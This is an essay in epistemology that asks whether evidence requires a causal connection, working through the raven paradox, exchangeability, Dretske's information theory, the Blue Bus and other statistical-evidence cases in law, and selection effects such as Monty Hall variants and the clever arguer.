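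Probability does no better here, because both hypotheses predict the observations with certainty, so the observations multiply the probability of each by the same factor. If "all emeralds are green" begins at 10%, "all emeralds are grue" begins at 0.01%, and the observations had a probability of 20% beforehand, the hypotheses end up at 50% and 0.05%. Green is still 1,000 times more probable than grue only because it started that way. Grue therefore doesn't favour either side, since both have to start with a preference for green, though the causal theorist can at least offer some explanation of where that preference comes from.

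The raven case is different because it has a good probabilistic answer, which goes back to Janina Hosiasson-Lindenbaum's work in 1940. Suppose a region contains a million objects, of which 900,000 are non-black and 100 are ravens. We think it equally likely that all the ravens are black or that ten of them are white. We pick an object at random. If it is a black raven, the probability that all ravens are black rises from 50% to 52.6%. If it is a white shoe or any other non-black non-raven, the probability rises to about 50.0003%. On this account the shoe supports the hypothesis, but so little that we reasonably ignore it.

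This calculation assumes a fixed number of non-black things, so each white raven would replace some other non-black thing. If white ravens would instead add to the number of non-black things, the shoe gives no support. Peden (2020), in *A conciliatory answer to the paradox of the ravens*, argues that the trouble comes from how we understand "confirms". When we hear that something confirms that all ravens are black, we take it to support the prediction that the next raven will be black. But a shoe could slightly support the generalisation without supporting that prediction.

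Ward, in *Resolving the Raven Paradox*, objects that nobody studies ravens by picking things at random. A sensible researcher looks where ravens might plausibly be a different colour, such as the Arctic, where many species have white varieties. She also can't randomly sample all ravens, because most are dead or not yet born. Ward thinks the researcher is really testing the causal hypothesis that being a raven, or something that necessarily goes with it, causes black plumage. She uses John Stuart Mill's method of agreement, looking for the one circumstance that all the cases share. If ravens from every environment that might matter are black, being a raven is the only candidate left. If there are no ravens in the Arctic, she can introduce some and see what happens. The causal hypothesis entails that all ravens are black, so this generalisation must be at least as probable as the hypothesis,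 and she can support it without examining non-ravens such as shoes.

Ward's account improves on Pennock's definition of evidence as an effect of the hypothesis, because a generalisation about ravens doesn't cause any particular raven to be black, whereas something in ravens may. It also gives good advice about where to look for evidence. But Ward states the whole account in probabilities, with beliefs about causes limiting which starting probabilities are reasonable, so it is not an alternative to probability. Ward also concedes that a person who did the calculation would probably find that the shoe gives very slight support. Probabilists can also explain the value of arctic ravens. If some ravens are white, arctic ones are more likely to be white than British ones, so a black arctic raven is more informative than a black British one. The probabilistic answer therefore explains why the shoe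 seems worthless at least as well as Ward's causal answer does, though Ward's gives more guidance on where the probabilities should come from.

### Support without direction

Support, unlike causation, runs in both directions, and the proof is short. Since P(h|e) is P(h and e)/P(e), the condition for e to confirm h, P(h|e) > P(h), is the same as

P(h and e) > P(h) × P(e).

Exchanging e and h doesn't change this inequality, so if e confirms h, then h confirms e (as long as neither has a probability of zero). Each also raises the other's probability by the same *factor*, P(h and e) divided by P(h) × P(e).

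Suppose that a town's water main bursts on 1% of days. The taps run dry on 90% of the days when it bursts and on 2% of other days. The road floods on 80% of the days when it bursts and on 5% of other days. Apart from the main, dry taps and floods have nothing to do with each other. The same formula then gives the following results:

| What we learn | What we ask about | Before | After | Factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
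| The main has burst | Dry taps | 2.9% | 90% | 31.25 |
| The taps are dry | A burst main | 1% | 31.25% | 31.25 |
| The taps are dry | A flooded road | 5.75% | 28.4% | 4.9 |
| The road has flooded | Dry taps | 2.9% | 14.2% | 4.9 |

Evidence can support an inference from cause to effect, from effect to cause, or from one effect of a common cause to another. Probabilists count it in their favour that a single definition covers all these cases without specifying which event caused which, while a causal theory has to list them separately.

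Mutual information has no direction either. Ay (2021), in *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality*, considers a device whose output Z copies one input, Y, and ignores a second input, X. If X always happens to match Y, then X and Z share as much information as possible, even though changing X alone would not change Z. Ay proposes a new measure of causal flow, which gives X a value of zero. Building it requires specifying how the device works, because the correlations among X, Y and Z do not determine that. An engineer who wants to control Z needs Ay's measure, but X is as useful as Y for predicting Z.

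### Learning from like cases

Observed ravens do not cause the colour of unobserved ones. The same is true of repeated trials, and probabilists have a detailed account of how we learn from them. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti based his on exchangeability. Trials are exchangeable for a person if she thinks the probability of a series of results depends on how many successes it contains but not on their order. If she throws a drawing pin three times and counts landing point up as a success, she gives success-success-failure the same probability as failure-success-success. It would be odd to treat a child's attempts to learn to ride a bicycle this way, since five falls followed by five successful rides is much more likely than the reverse.

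De Finetti proved that if a person regards a series of tosses of a pin as exchangeable, however long the series might go on, her probabilities are exactly what they would be if she believed the pin had some fixed but unknown tendency to land point up. She need not believe that any such tendency exists.

If she also treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, we can derive a rule that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had found in the eighteenth century. The probability of s successes in n trials, in any particular order, is the average of p^s × (1 − p)^(n − s) over all values of p, which works out as s!(n − s)!/(n + 1)!. (The exclamation mark means the product of all whole numbers up to that one.) The probability of the same results followed by another success is (s + 1)!(n − s)!/(n + 2)!. Dividing the second by the first gives the probability that the next trial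 will be a success:

(s + 1)/(n + 2).

Under Laplace's rule of succession, the probability that the next trial succeeds is 1/2 before any trials and 11/12 after ten successes in ten trials. After two successes in two trials it is 3/4, the same value Carnap's measure gave for the third raven.

A different process gives the same probabilities. Someone draws a ball from a bag containing one black ball and one white, puts it back with another of the same colour, and keeps repeating this. After s black balls in n draws, s + 1 of the n + 2 balls in the bag are black, so the probability that the next ball is black is (s + 1)/(n + 2), as in Laplace's rule. Each draw changes the bag and so affects later draws, whereas throwing the pin doesn't change the pin. But because the two processes give every series of results the same probability, a person who knows those probabilities can forecast just as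 well without knowing which process she is watching.

Causal theorists reply that we treat the throws as alike because we assume that they have a common source. The same pin, with the same shape and weight, produces them all, and we would not pool its results with those of a thrown hat. *A Neglected Response to the Paradoxes of Confirmation* makes a similar argument against philosophers who deny that there are real causes. To learn about all ravens from the observed ones, we have to assume that the observed ones are representative. Without causes, the paper argues, this amounts to assuming that all ravens are like the ones we have seen, which is what we wanted to find out.

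De Finetti answers that exchangeability is only a judgement of symmetry. It describes a person's opinions about the throws, not what produces the throws. She may make the judgement because of her beliefs about causes, but she may also make it out of ignorance. If somebody hands her a list of results and she doesn't know where they came from, she has no reason to treat the third entry differently from the seventh.

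This is a fair answer, since the theorem doesn't involve causes. But the judgement of symmetry is not enough for learning. A person who is certain that each throw has an independent 1/2 chance of success also thinks that the order doesn't matter, yet after ten successes in a row she will still give the next throw a probability of 1/2, like someone who gives Carnap's eight descriptions equal weight. To learn, she must start out unsure about the pin's tendency, and de Finetti put almost no restrictions on what she may reasonably think about it. The causal theorist can say that knowledge of causes makes some starting opinions better than others. This is plausible, but it gives causes a role in choosing the starting probabilities, which then change with evidence according to the rules of probability, and it doesn't show that only causes can play that role.

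In some cases a different kind of knowledge is enough. Ward concedes that a pollster who can draw voters at random doesn't need to confirm any claim about what causes votes. In a random sample of 1,000 voters, a candidate's share will be within about three points of the true share roughly nineteen times out of twenty, whatever made people vote as they did. The sample is evidence about the other voters because of how the pollster chose it. She does have to know that her choice had nothing to do with how people voted, but that is knowledge of the absence of a causal connection.

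### Two television sets

The best-known argument that information does not require a causal link between signal and source comes from Fred Dretske's book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). Dretske imagines two television sets tuned to the same broadcast. A person watching one set can tell what is on the other, although neither set affects the other.

Dretske thinks information depends on regularities that hold as a matter of law. He says in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983) that a signal carries the information that something is so only if the signal, together with what the receiver already knows, gives it a probability of 1. He argues that with any lower threshold, information could be lost along a chain even though every link passes it on. If the threshold were 0.9 and each of two links had a probability of 0.91, the end-to-end probability could be as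 low as 0.83. Evidence requires much less than a probability of 1. The barometer gives a storm a probability of only 0.61, so it does not carry the information that a storm is coming, but it is still evidence of one.

Dretske also excludes coincidences. Suppose that whenever one man dials a certain number, a stranger elsewhere dials another by pure chance. The ringing of the second phone carries no information about the first call, however well the two have matched so far, because nothing makes the match dependable. This partly answers the causal theorist's complaint about coincidences in the barometer log. But Dretske requires only a lawful regularity between the two things, which can hold without one causing the other.

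Dretske's *Epistemology and Information* also has an example in which the causal story hardly changes while the information does. Eight employees draw lots for an unpleasant job, Herman loses, and a messenger takes their employer a memo with Herman's name on it. If memos always name the loser, this one carries three bits of information, all that the draw generated. If the messenger has lost the memo and written a new one with a name chosen at random, the replacement carries none, even if he happens to write "Herman". If the employees have secretly agreed to name Herman whenever the frail Barbara loses, memos carry 2.75 bits on average, and one naming Herman leaves two possible losers. In every version the draw leads to a memo on the employer's desk. To say how the versions differ, we need the probability that each employee lost, given the name on the memo.

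The television sets, like the barometer, refute the claim that evidence must be a cause or an effect of what it supports, and they also refute Pennock's narrower definition. The bag of balls counts against the belief requirement, because someone can forecast the next draw well without a correct belief about how the draws are connected. None of these examples refutes the broad causal requirement, since the broadcast causes both pictures and the burst main causes both the dry taps and the flood. They also do not refute the conceptual requirement, because a person with no concept of cause might be unable to judge which trials are alike.

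But the broad requirement survives partly because it is so easy to meet. Two television sets tuned to *different* channels also have a common cause if the same power station supplies both, yet the presence of a newsreader on one screen is no evidence of what is on the other. To exclude such pairs, a defender of the requirement has to say how much the common cause must affect each member of the pair, and the obvious way to measure that is with probabilities.

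## Attempts to state the causal requirement exactly

If almost any two things share some cause, a causal requirement is useful only when it specifies which causal connections count. Much of the work on this question has come from a puzzle about evidence in court.

### Buses and gatecrashers

A carelessly driven bus injures a pedestrian and does not stop. Nobody knows which company owned it, but the Blue Bus Company runs 80% of the buses on that route. In an ordinary civil lawsuit, the pedestrian only has to show that her claim is more probable than not. The probability that the bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company seems to be 0.8, yet most people think she should lose if she has no other evidence, and courts generally agree. The legal scholar Laurence Tribe published a version of the problem in 1971, and Harvard's *Blue Bus* presents it as an exercise. It resembles a real lawsuit from 1945,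 in which a careless bus driver harmed a Mrs Smith on Main Street. The company she sued had the only franchise for a bus line there, but the court thought that "mathematical chances" were not enough.

Courts do accept other kinds of uncertain evidence. In *Belief, Credence, and Norms*, Buchak (2014) compares the Blue Bus case with one in which two companies run equal numbers of green buses. An eyewitness says the bus belonged to the Green Bus Company, but it was dark, and in such conditions she is wrong 25% of the time. The probability that she is right is 0.75, lower than the 0.8 in the Blue Bus case, but a court could find the Green Bus Company liable.

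The philosopher Jonathan Cohen had invented a more extreme case in 1977. A thousand people are in the seats at a rodeo, and only 499 of them paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and nobody can say whether a particular spectator, A, paid or climbed over the fence. The probability that A did not pay is 0.501, so the organisers should apparently win if they sue him for the admission money. But they have the same evidence against the other 999 spectators, so they could collect from everyone, including the 499 who paid.

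Hardly anyone in this debate denies that the 80% figure supports the claim about the bus. Someone who had to bet on which company owned the bus should bet on the Blue Bus Company. The participants disagree about whether such a figure can justify an outright belief or a verdict and, if it can't, what is missing.

### Thomson's guarantee

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, suggests that a causal connection is missing. In her version, a taxi weaves across the road at night and forces Mrs Smith to crash. Mrs Smith can't see the taxi's colour, but six out of ten cabs in town that night belong to Red Cab and the rest to Green Cab. Thomson describes three kinds of further evidence that would make us more willing to hold Red Cab liable. A witness might say that the cab looked red to him, which its being red would explain. Red Cab might have given its drivers a party that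 evening that became a drunken brawl, which would help to explain the accident. Or a red cab might have hit a parked car four blocks further on, with its driver showing signs of drink, and his drunkenness would explain both crashes.

In each case the new fact is a possible effect of Red Cab's involvement, a possible cause of it, or an effect of the same cause. According to Thomson, the proportion of red cabs in town is none of these. She allows that statistics can be causally connected with a fact. For example, if a company's workforce has a very different racial make-up from the local population, this suggests that the company intends to discriminate. That intention would explain both the figures and the company's refusal to hire a particular applicant.

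Thomson saw that it isn't enough for the evidence to have some causal connection with the accident. Mrs Smith's impression of a cab has such a connection, since a cab caused it, and if the cab was red then a red cab caused it. But her impression would have been the same if the cab had been green, so it is evidence that a cab was there but not that the cab was red. The feature that distinguishes Red Cab's cabs from the others has to help produce the evidence.

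Thomson uses lotteries to explain why the causal connection should matter. Bert holds five of the hundred tickets in a lottery, so Alfred rightly thinks that Bert has a 95% chance of losing. Even if Bert loses, Alfred did not know that he would. Alice knows that the ticket seller tore up Bertha's stub and that the organisers will draw the winner from the stubs. Tearing up the stub causes Bertha to lose and so guarantees it, which makes it much more plausible that Alice knows Bertha will lose. Raising the odds against Bert would not give Alfred this kind of guarantee.

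Thomson thinks that a jury needs a guarantee too. Suppose two men independently try to kill a third. One fires 95 pellets, the other fires five, and a single pellet kills the victim. If a jury convicts the first man of murder because he fired 95 of the 100 pellets, it is just luck if the verdict is true. A witness may also be mistaken, but Thomson requires only that the jury be sure enough that it *has* a guarantee. In a civil case, the jury need only think it more probable than not that it has one. It can think this if it hears a witness who is right 75% of the time, but not if it hears only about the proportion of buses, whatever that proportion is.

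This explains how a weaker witness can justify a verdict when a stronger statistic can't. But it is an account of when a verdict is just, and Thomson accepts that a rational person with Mrs Smith's evidence *must* believe to degree 0.6 that the cab was red. So on her view the numbers support the claim even without the causal connection. The connection supplies something else that a jury needs before it imposes a penalty.

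### Belief and degrees of confidence

Buchak applies the same contrast outside the courtroom. Philosophers call a degree of confidence, measured from 0 to 1, a credence, and many have hoped to define belief as a credence above some threshold. If that were right, anyone who believes the green bus was to blame with a credence of 0.75 should also believe the blue bus was to blame if their credence in that is 0.8.

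In another of Buchak's examples, somebody leaves a seminar room and comes back to find her phone gone. Only Jake and Barbara were there. If men are ten times more likely than women to steal phones, her credence that Jake took it should be 10/11, or about 0.91. Buchak thinks she still shouldn't believe he did it, and that Jake could fairly complain that she has no evidence about him in particular. If instead men and women were equally likely to steal phones, and a witness who is right 90% of the time reported seeing Jake take it, her credence should be slightly lower, at 0.9, but she could reasonably believe he did it.

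A guilty look on Jake's face could also justify belief. Buchak suggests this is because, if Jake is guilty, his guilt caused the look but did not cause him to be a man. If he had not stolen the phone, he would not have looked guilty, but he would still have been a man. She proposes that belief depends on causal relations of this kind and credence does not, so belief cannot be defined in terms of credence. The same probabilities can hold between two things whether or not one causes the other.

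The difference does not seem to lie in how well each credence would survive new evidence. Buchak checks this by adding an independent witness, right 75% of the time, who names the other company. The credence that the blue bus was to blame, which rests on statistics, holds up slightly better. It falls from 0.8 to about 0.57, while the credence that the green bus was to blame falls from 0.75 to 0.5.

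Buchak argues that this matters for blame, because we need to believe that a person did something, not just think it very likely, before we hold it against him. She does not say that statistics can never justify belief. She suggests that the causal condition explains why they fail to do so in these cases, and the condition still allows credence to respond to any fact that changes the probability.

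### What mock jurors do

Both proposals depend on the judgement that bare statistics are defective, and the psychologist Gary Wells tested in 1992 whether ordinary people share it. *The Role of Mental Simulation in Causal Decision Making* (Niedermeier 1999) describes two of his conditions. Participants acted as jurors in a lawsuit over a dog killed by a bus. The dog's owner, Mrs Prob, was colour-blind and couldn't say what colour the bus was. Only two companies, Blue Bus and Gray Bus, used the road, with ten buses each. The jurors were told to find for whichever side had the more probable case.

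In one version, an official testified that the tyre tracks at the scene matched 80% of the blue buses and 20% of the grey ones. In the other, he testified that he had compared the tracks with all the buses, using a method that is correct 80% of the time, and believed that a blue bus had killed the dog. Both groups of jurors put the probability that a blue bus was responsible at nearly 80%. But fewer than 20% of those who heard the first version found the company liable, compared with nearly 70% of those who heard the second.

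This shows that people's verdicts do not depend only on the probabilities they give. It is much weaker evidence that they are looking for a causal connection, because the tyre tracks have one. The bus that killed the dog left them. Before seeing the tracks, a juror should give each company a probability of 1/2. The tracks match eight blue buses and two grey ones, and were four times as likely if the bus was blue as if it was grey, so the probability that a blue bus did it rises to 8/10. The official's opinion has the same effect on the probability, and it reaches the court by a longer causal route, through his examination of the same tracks.

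Wells himself thought that evidence sways a juror only if her belief about what happened affects her belief about the evidence. A juror who decides that a grey bus killed the dog must conclude that the official was wrong, but she can still accept the percentages. *The Effects of Low versus High Cognitive Load on Judgments of Probability* (Tripp 2010) reports that later experiments, described in *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence* (Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé 1999), counted against this explanation. Jurors in those experiments also accepted a computer program's conclusion as readily as a human witness's, so trust in people does not explain the effect. The most successful explanation was that jurors hold back when they can easily imagine another culprit, but it accounted for only part of the difference.

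Arkes, Shoots-Reinhard and Mayes (2012), in *Disjunction Between Probability and Verdict in Juror Decision Making*, reproduced Wells's result and added a witness whose testimony had no bearing on which company was responsible. The testimony did not change the jurors' probability estimates, but it significantly changed their verdicts. A causal condition of the kind Thomson or Buchak wants would give this testimony no weight. So verdicts are a poor guide to which evidence has the right causal connection, and defending the condition requires another argument.

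The law is not consistent either. According to *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts* (2025), courts treat purely statistical evidence as sufficient in toxic torts, which are lawsuits over harm from dangerous substances. For example, if people living near a factory get a certain disease at three times the usual rate, roughly two thirds of the patients there are ill because of the factory, but often nothing about a particular patient shows whether she is one of them. *Statistical Evidence* (2022) argues that statistics alone should be sufficient even for a criminal conviction. If that is right, the Blue Bus case needs no causal explanation, because the pedestrian should win.

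### Five versions of the condition

*Against causal conditions* (2025) examines whether anyone can state a causal condition on rational belief that gives the right answers. It considers five versions, each stating what evidence must be like for a belief that some event occurred to rest rationally on it.

1. But-for cause: the evidence would not exist if the event had not occurred.
2. Hypothetical cause: if the event did occur, it is the most plausible causal explanation of the evidence.
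3. Hypothetical cause for ampliative beliefs: this is the same condition, but it applies only to beliefs that go beyond what the evidence guarantees.
4. Causal connection: for ampliative beliefs, there is plausibly some causal connection between the evidence and the event.
5. Proximate causal connection: for ampliative beliefs, there is plausibly a *close* causal connection between them.

The but-for version requires that the evidence would not exist without the event, so the condition can be met only if the event happened. A false belief could then never be rational, however misleading the evidence. A juror also couldn't tell whether the eyewitness's testimony met the condition until she knew whose bus it was, and she needs the testimony to find that out.

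The but-for version is no better as a condition on evidence in the weak sense. It implies that healthy people who test positive for a rare disease have no evidence of being ill, because they got that result without having the disease. Yet they have the same reason to worry as the ill people who test positive, and neither they nor their doctors can tell the two groups apart.

Hypothetical cause avoids this problem because it concerns what the event would explain if it had occurred. If the bus belonged to the Green Bus Company, the most plausible explanation for the witness's statement is that she saw it. The accident could not explain why the Blue Bus Company runs 80% of the buses. The condition therefore gives the answers Buchak wants in both cases.

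The condition fails if the Blue Bus Company runs every bus in the country. The accident did not cause this monopoly, so the condition forbids us to believe that the bus was blue, although it must have been. Restricting the condition to ampliative beliefs solves this, since here the evidence entails the conclusion. Oddly, though, the restricted condition would forbid the belief if the company ran all but one of a million buses, and allow it once the company bought the last one. Someone who agrees with Thomson about lotteries will accept this, since Thomson holds that no odds are ever high enough.

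The restricted version still excludes too much. In the paper's inheritance case, somebody throws a rich old person out of a window. Alfred had recently married the victim after a short online relationship and is the sole heir. He has large gambling debts, and he spent fifteen years in prison for killing another rich old person in the same way, also just after marrying them. If there is no evidence in his favour, it seems reasonable to believe that he did it, and criminal courts routinely hear evidence of motive and past behaviour. But the murder cannot have caused the debts or the earlier crime, because they came first.

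Requiring a trace of the event, as some people may feel a jury should before it convicts Alfred, rules out every ampliative belief about the future, since evidence for a future event always comes before it. Under this requirement, nobody could rationally believe that an ice cube in a hot pan will melt. The same defect makes Pennock's definition of evidence as an effect of the hypothesis very hard to accept.

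The causal connection version lets the connection run in any direction, as Thomson does and as Goldman did in his theory of knowledge. The ice cube now meets the requirement, and so do Alfred's motive and his past, since his debts may have caused the murder and a desire for money may have caused both killings.

The paper next tests this version on a jewel theft. Only Lynn, Jerry and Ben could get past the biometric checks into the room, but Lynn was at a conference on the other side of the world and Jerry was in a coma, so we should believe that Ben took the jewel. This looks like a counterexample, because no plausible causal connection links Lynn's conference or Jerry's coma with Ben's theft. But we also know that there was a jewel and that Ben knew about it, and these facts would help to cause his theft. The case is therefore consistent with the condition if only *some* of the evidence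 has to be causally connected.

But the condition now excludes almost nothing. Suppose someone sees a comet and concludes that he will win the lottery. The comet and the announcement of the winner share a cause, since the early universe and the laws of nature led to both. His belief therefore meets the condition, as does nearly any other belief about a physical event, however silly. The same difficulty came up with the television sets on different channels.

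Requiring a *close* causal connection excludes the comet and keeps Alfred, the ice cube and the jewel thief. The paper finds no counterexample to this version, though it would still need to specify how close the connection must be. But this version also admits the Blue Bus statistic, even though philosophers introduced the causal condition to explain what is wrong with bare statistics. When the Blue Bus Company bought its buses, it brought about both its 80% share and the possibility of one of its buses hitting the pedestrian. Similarly, the decision to hold a rodeo led to both A's presence and the count of 499 payers.

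Strict versions of the causal requirement exclude motives, past conduct and forecasts as evidence, while loose versions admit comets, or at least bus statistics. *Against causal conditions* concludes that epistemologists may do better to stop looking for a causal condition on belief, knowledge or legal liability.

### The route from the fact to the evidence

A defender of the requirement can reply that it is for a causal route by which the evidence would have differed if the fact had differed, rather than for a shared cause, near or remote. This is close to Thomson's remark about the cab's distinguishing feature. If a yellow bus had hit the pedestrian instead of the green one, light from a different bus would have reached the witness, and she would probably have said something else. The Blue Bus Company would have run 80% of the buses whoever hit the pedestrian, and the comet would have crossed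 the sky whoever won the lottery. So this reply deals with both the statistics and the comet without relying on a vague notion of closeness.

"Would have differed" has to be meant causally, because probabilities do not distinguish the statistic from the witness. Suppose a lawyer knows only that the Blue Bus Company runs either 80% or 20% of the buses, and thinks both equally likely. The probability that the company's share is 80% is then 0.8 if the bus was blue and 0.2 if it was not. A witness who is right 80% of the time gives the same likelihoods. To separate the two, we have to imagine swapping the bus while leaving the past alone, and ask whether the evidence changes.

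But under that test, Alfred's debts no longer count as evidence, because he would have owed just as much if he had lost his nerve at the last moment. The barometer's fall does not count either, since it would have happened that morning even if something had later dispersed the storm. So the reply, read strictly, again restricts evidence to effects.

The natural repair is to also allow causation to run from the evidence to the hypothesis, or from a common cause to both. Changing the debts could change whether Alfred kills, and changing the pressure changes both the barometer and the weather. The comet still fails this requirement, because a different early universe might have contained no comet and no lottery, but nothing about it would make lottery wins more common after comets.

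The bus statistic, however, now qualifies too. If the Blue Bus Company had run only 5% of the buses, one of them would have been much less likely to hit this pedestrian, just as Red Cab's party made one of its drivers more likely to crash. Thomson could correctly answer that the party, unlike the number of cabs, explains the wild driving. But the dispute is about which company owned the weaving cab, and the number of cabs each company has on the road affects that at least as directly as a party does.

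Another way to separate testimony from statistics is to ask what would need explaining if the belief were false. *When probability is not enough*, an essay on Oxford University Press's blog, points out that if a witness says the bus was blue and it wasn't, there has to be some reason, such as a lie, a hallucination or a false memory. If 90% of the buses are blue and this one wasn't, no special explanation is needed. This does seem to be a real difference, though the essay leaves open whether it justifies treating the two kinds of evidence differently. But it doesn't require the evidence to be an effect or a cause of anything in particular.

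The repaired version seems to give the right answer about the buses for evidence in the weak sense. The 80% figure is a reason to be more confident that the bus was blue, as Thomson and Buchak both accept, so a requirement on evidence ought to admit it. The causal theorist can then add a further condition for verdicts and outright belief. But the repaired version excludes the comet because comets and lottery wins do not vary together, and the probabilistic view already excludes it for that reason. The causal part adds only that when two things do vary together, the variation must have a causal source.

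Lynn's conference is a counterexample even to that. If the three suspects were equally likely at first, learning that Lynn was abroad raises the probability that Ben is the thief from 1/3 to 1/2, and then learning about Jerry's coma raises it to almost 1. But changing Lynn's travel plans need not have affected what Ben did, and nothing need have influenced both. Her whereabouts bear on Ben's guilt only because we already know that one of the three took the jewel.

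## Whether it matters how a fact came to be observed

On the probabilistic view, one fact supports another if it makes the other more probable, regardless of what causes what. But two people who start with the same opinions and see the same thing can rightly draw different conclusions if it came to their notice in different ways. This is probably the best argument that probabilities leave something out, since how a fact comes to someone's notice looks like a causal question.

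### Four game-show hosts

A game show contestant faces three doors, one of which has a car behind it. Each door is equally likely to be the one. She picks door 1. The host opens door 3, shows her that the car is not there, and asks whether she wants to switch to door 2. In 1990 the magazine columnist Marilyn vos Savant wrote that switching wins two times out of three. Thousands of people wrote to her about this puzzle, known as the Monty Hall problem, and some professional mathematicians insisted that she was wrong.

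Vos Savant was right about the host most people imagine, who knows where the car is and always opens another door without revealing it. The usual explanation is that door 1 began with a 1/3 chance, and the host was always going to reveal a door without the car, so door 1 still has a 1/3 chance. Rosenthal (2008), in *Monty Hall, Monty Fall, Monty Crawl*, calls this explanation shaky because people are tempted to give it for other hosts too. If the host slips on a banana peel and knocks open door 3, which happens not to have the car, the two closed doors are equally likely to have it.

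Rosenthal asks how probable the observation would be for each position of the car. Because the doors are equally likely at first, their new probabilities are proportional to these likelihoods. If the car is behind door 1, the host who knows where it is can open door 2 or door 3, so he opens door 3 half the time. If it is behind door 2, he has to open door 3. The likelihoods of 1/2 and 1 give door 2 a chance of 2/3. The host who slips is equally likely to hit door 3 in either case, so doors 1 and 2 remain equally likely.

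The table shows what to expect from 600 games in which the contestant picks door 1 and the car is behind each door 200 times. It counts the games in which the host opens door 3 and the car is not there. The third host is also Rosenthal's, and the fourth comes from Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*

| The host | Car behind door 1 | Car behind door 2 | Chance that switching wins |
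| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knows where the car is, avoids it, and chooses at random if he has a choice | 100 | 200 | 2/3 |
| Opens door 2 or door 3 at random | 100 | 100 | 1/2 |
| Knows where the car is, avoids it, and opens the lowest-numbered door he can | 0 | 200 | 1 |
| Opens one of the other doors only if the contestant has picked the car | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The contestant sees the same open door in every row. The 1/2 for the random host depends on 100 further games in which he opens door 3 and reveals the car. Pynes, in *If Monty Hall Falls or Crawls*, argues that Rosenthal's banana-peel story is logically equivalent to the original problem, and offers a different version in which the chances are even. Anyone telling the story should therefore say that the host could have revealed the car.

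The hosts also pose a problem for the causal requirement. The contestant's choice does not affect where the car is, the car's location does not affect her choice, and we can suppose that nothing influences both. A viewer might turn on the television just after the host who knows has opened door 3. He can't tell whether she picked door 1 or door 2, so he thinks the car is equally likely to be behind either. When he learns that she picked door 1, the probability that the car is behind door 2 rises to 2/3. Her choice is evidence of where the car is, although the two share only an effect, the opening of door 3. The broad definition of a causal connection does not count shared effects. With the random host, her choice would not be evidence of the car's location.

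A defender of the requirement can answer, as in the jewel theft case, that the requirement applies to the viewer's evidence as a whole. That evidence includes the open door, and the car's position influenced which door the host opened.

### Drawing a black crow

I. J. Good's example of a black bird that counts against "all ravens are black" also depends on how the bird was observed. Good (1967), in *The White Shoe Is a Red Herring*, uses crows and supposes that we live in one of two possible worlds. One has 100 black crows, the other has 1,000 black crows and one white one, and each also has a million other birds. Somebody draws a bird at random from all the birds in our world, and it is a black crow.

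The probability of drawing a black crow is 100/1,000,100 in the first world, or about 1 in 10,000, and 1,000/1,001,001 in the second, or about 1 in 1,000. The draw therefore favours the second world by 9.99 to 1. If we considered the two worlds equally likely beforehand, the probability that all crows are black falls from 50% to about 9%.

Good splits the evidence into two steps. Learning that the bird is a crow favours the second world by ten to one, because crows are ten times as common there. Learning that this crow is black then favours the first world, but only by 1.001 to 1, because 1,000 of the 1,001 crows in the second world are black. Good thinks an instance seems to support a generalisation because finding that a bird is black does support "all crows are black" once we know the bird is a crow.

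If someone had drawn the bird from the crows alone, only the factor of 1.001 would apply, and the black crow would raise the probability that all crows are black from 50% to 50.02%. If a dealer had gone out to buy a black crow, he would have found one whether or not all crows are black, so the bird would be no evidence either way. If a keeper had searched every crow for a non-black one, and brought back a black one only because he found none, the bird would prove that all crows are black.

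Hempel (1967), in *The White Shoe*, set the example aside because its evidence includes the contents of the two worlds and how someone picked the bird. He also pointed out that an object supports a hypothesis only under some description. A black crow with an albino sister confirms "all crows are black" when described as black, but disconfirms it when described as the sister of an albino crow.

Hempel's objection to Good also helps the probabilist, who can count how we found the bird as part of our background knowledge. Fitelson and Hawthorne accordingly treat confirmation as a relation between evidence, hypothesis and background knowledge, and they include the random draw in the background knowledge.

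### The clever arguer and the fishing net

People also select facts on purpose. Yudkowsky imagines two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Some signs, such as a blue stamp, are more common on boxes with diamonds but don't prove that a box has one. The owner of box B hires a clever arguer, who may leave out facts but may not say anything false. The arguer first concludes that the diamond is in box B and then lists the signs that favour it. An honest inquirer looks at all the signs before deciding. Both may truthfully report that box B has a blue stamp.

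Yudkowsky uses a coin to show why the same report can provide different amounts of evidence. The coin lands heads either 2/3 or 1/3 of the time, and the two biases are equally likely at the start. Each head therefore favours the heads-biased coin by two to one, and each tail favours the tails-biased coin equally. Somebody flips the coin ten times and truthfully says that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. Yudkowsky says the probability that the coin is heads-biased could then be almost anything.

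Suppose the speaker decided beforehand to report those three flips, whatever they showed. Three heads then favour the heads-biased coin by eight to one, so its probability is 89%. If instead she always reports every head, the other seven flips were tails. That makes four more tails than heads, so the probability of a heads-biased coin is only 6%.

Now suppose that she wants her listeners to believe that the coin is heads-biased. Whenever there are at least three heads, she reports three of them, chosen at random, and says nothing about the rest. She can do this 99.7% of the time with a heads-biased coin and 70% of the time with a tails-biased one. Her report therefore favours the heads-biased coin by only 1.4 to 1, which gives it a probability of 59%. A weak case from an advocate can even be good evidence against the side she argues for. If she could report only two heads, her listeners should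 conclude that there were only two in ten flips, which gives the heads-biased coin a probability of about 1.5%.

The listener's evidence is therefore that this speaker, with these habits, made this report. Yudkowsky warns against using this point to dismiss every unwelcome argument as selective. Someone who knows the best arguments for her own side has no reason to suspect that an opponent is hiding others, so the blue stamp on box B still counts as evidence. He also thinks that two clever arguers with opposed interests are almost as good as one honest inquirer. Courts rely on this, since any fact in the case should help either the prosecution or the defence.

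A selection effect occurs when the method of observation makes us more likely to observe some facts than others, even if nobody intends it. The astronomer Arthur Eddington illustrated this in 1939 with a fishing net, and Kotzen (2012), in *Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments*, uses a version of the case. Somebody wants to know whether a pond has mostly large or mostly small fish, and her net catches one fish at a time. Suppose that 80% of the fish are large in the first case and 20% in the second. If the net caught large and small fish equally well, catching a large fish would favour mostly large fish by four to one. But the holes in the net are too big to hold a small fish, so any fish she caught would be large in either case, and her catch is no evidence about which kind of pond it is.

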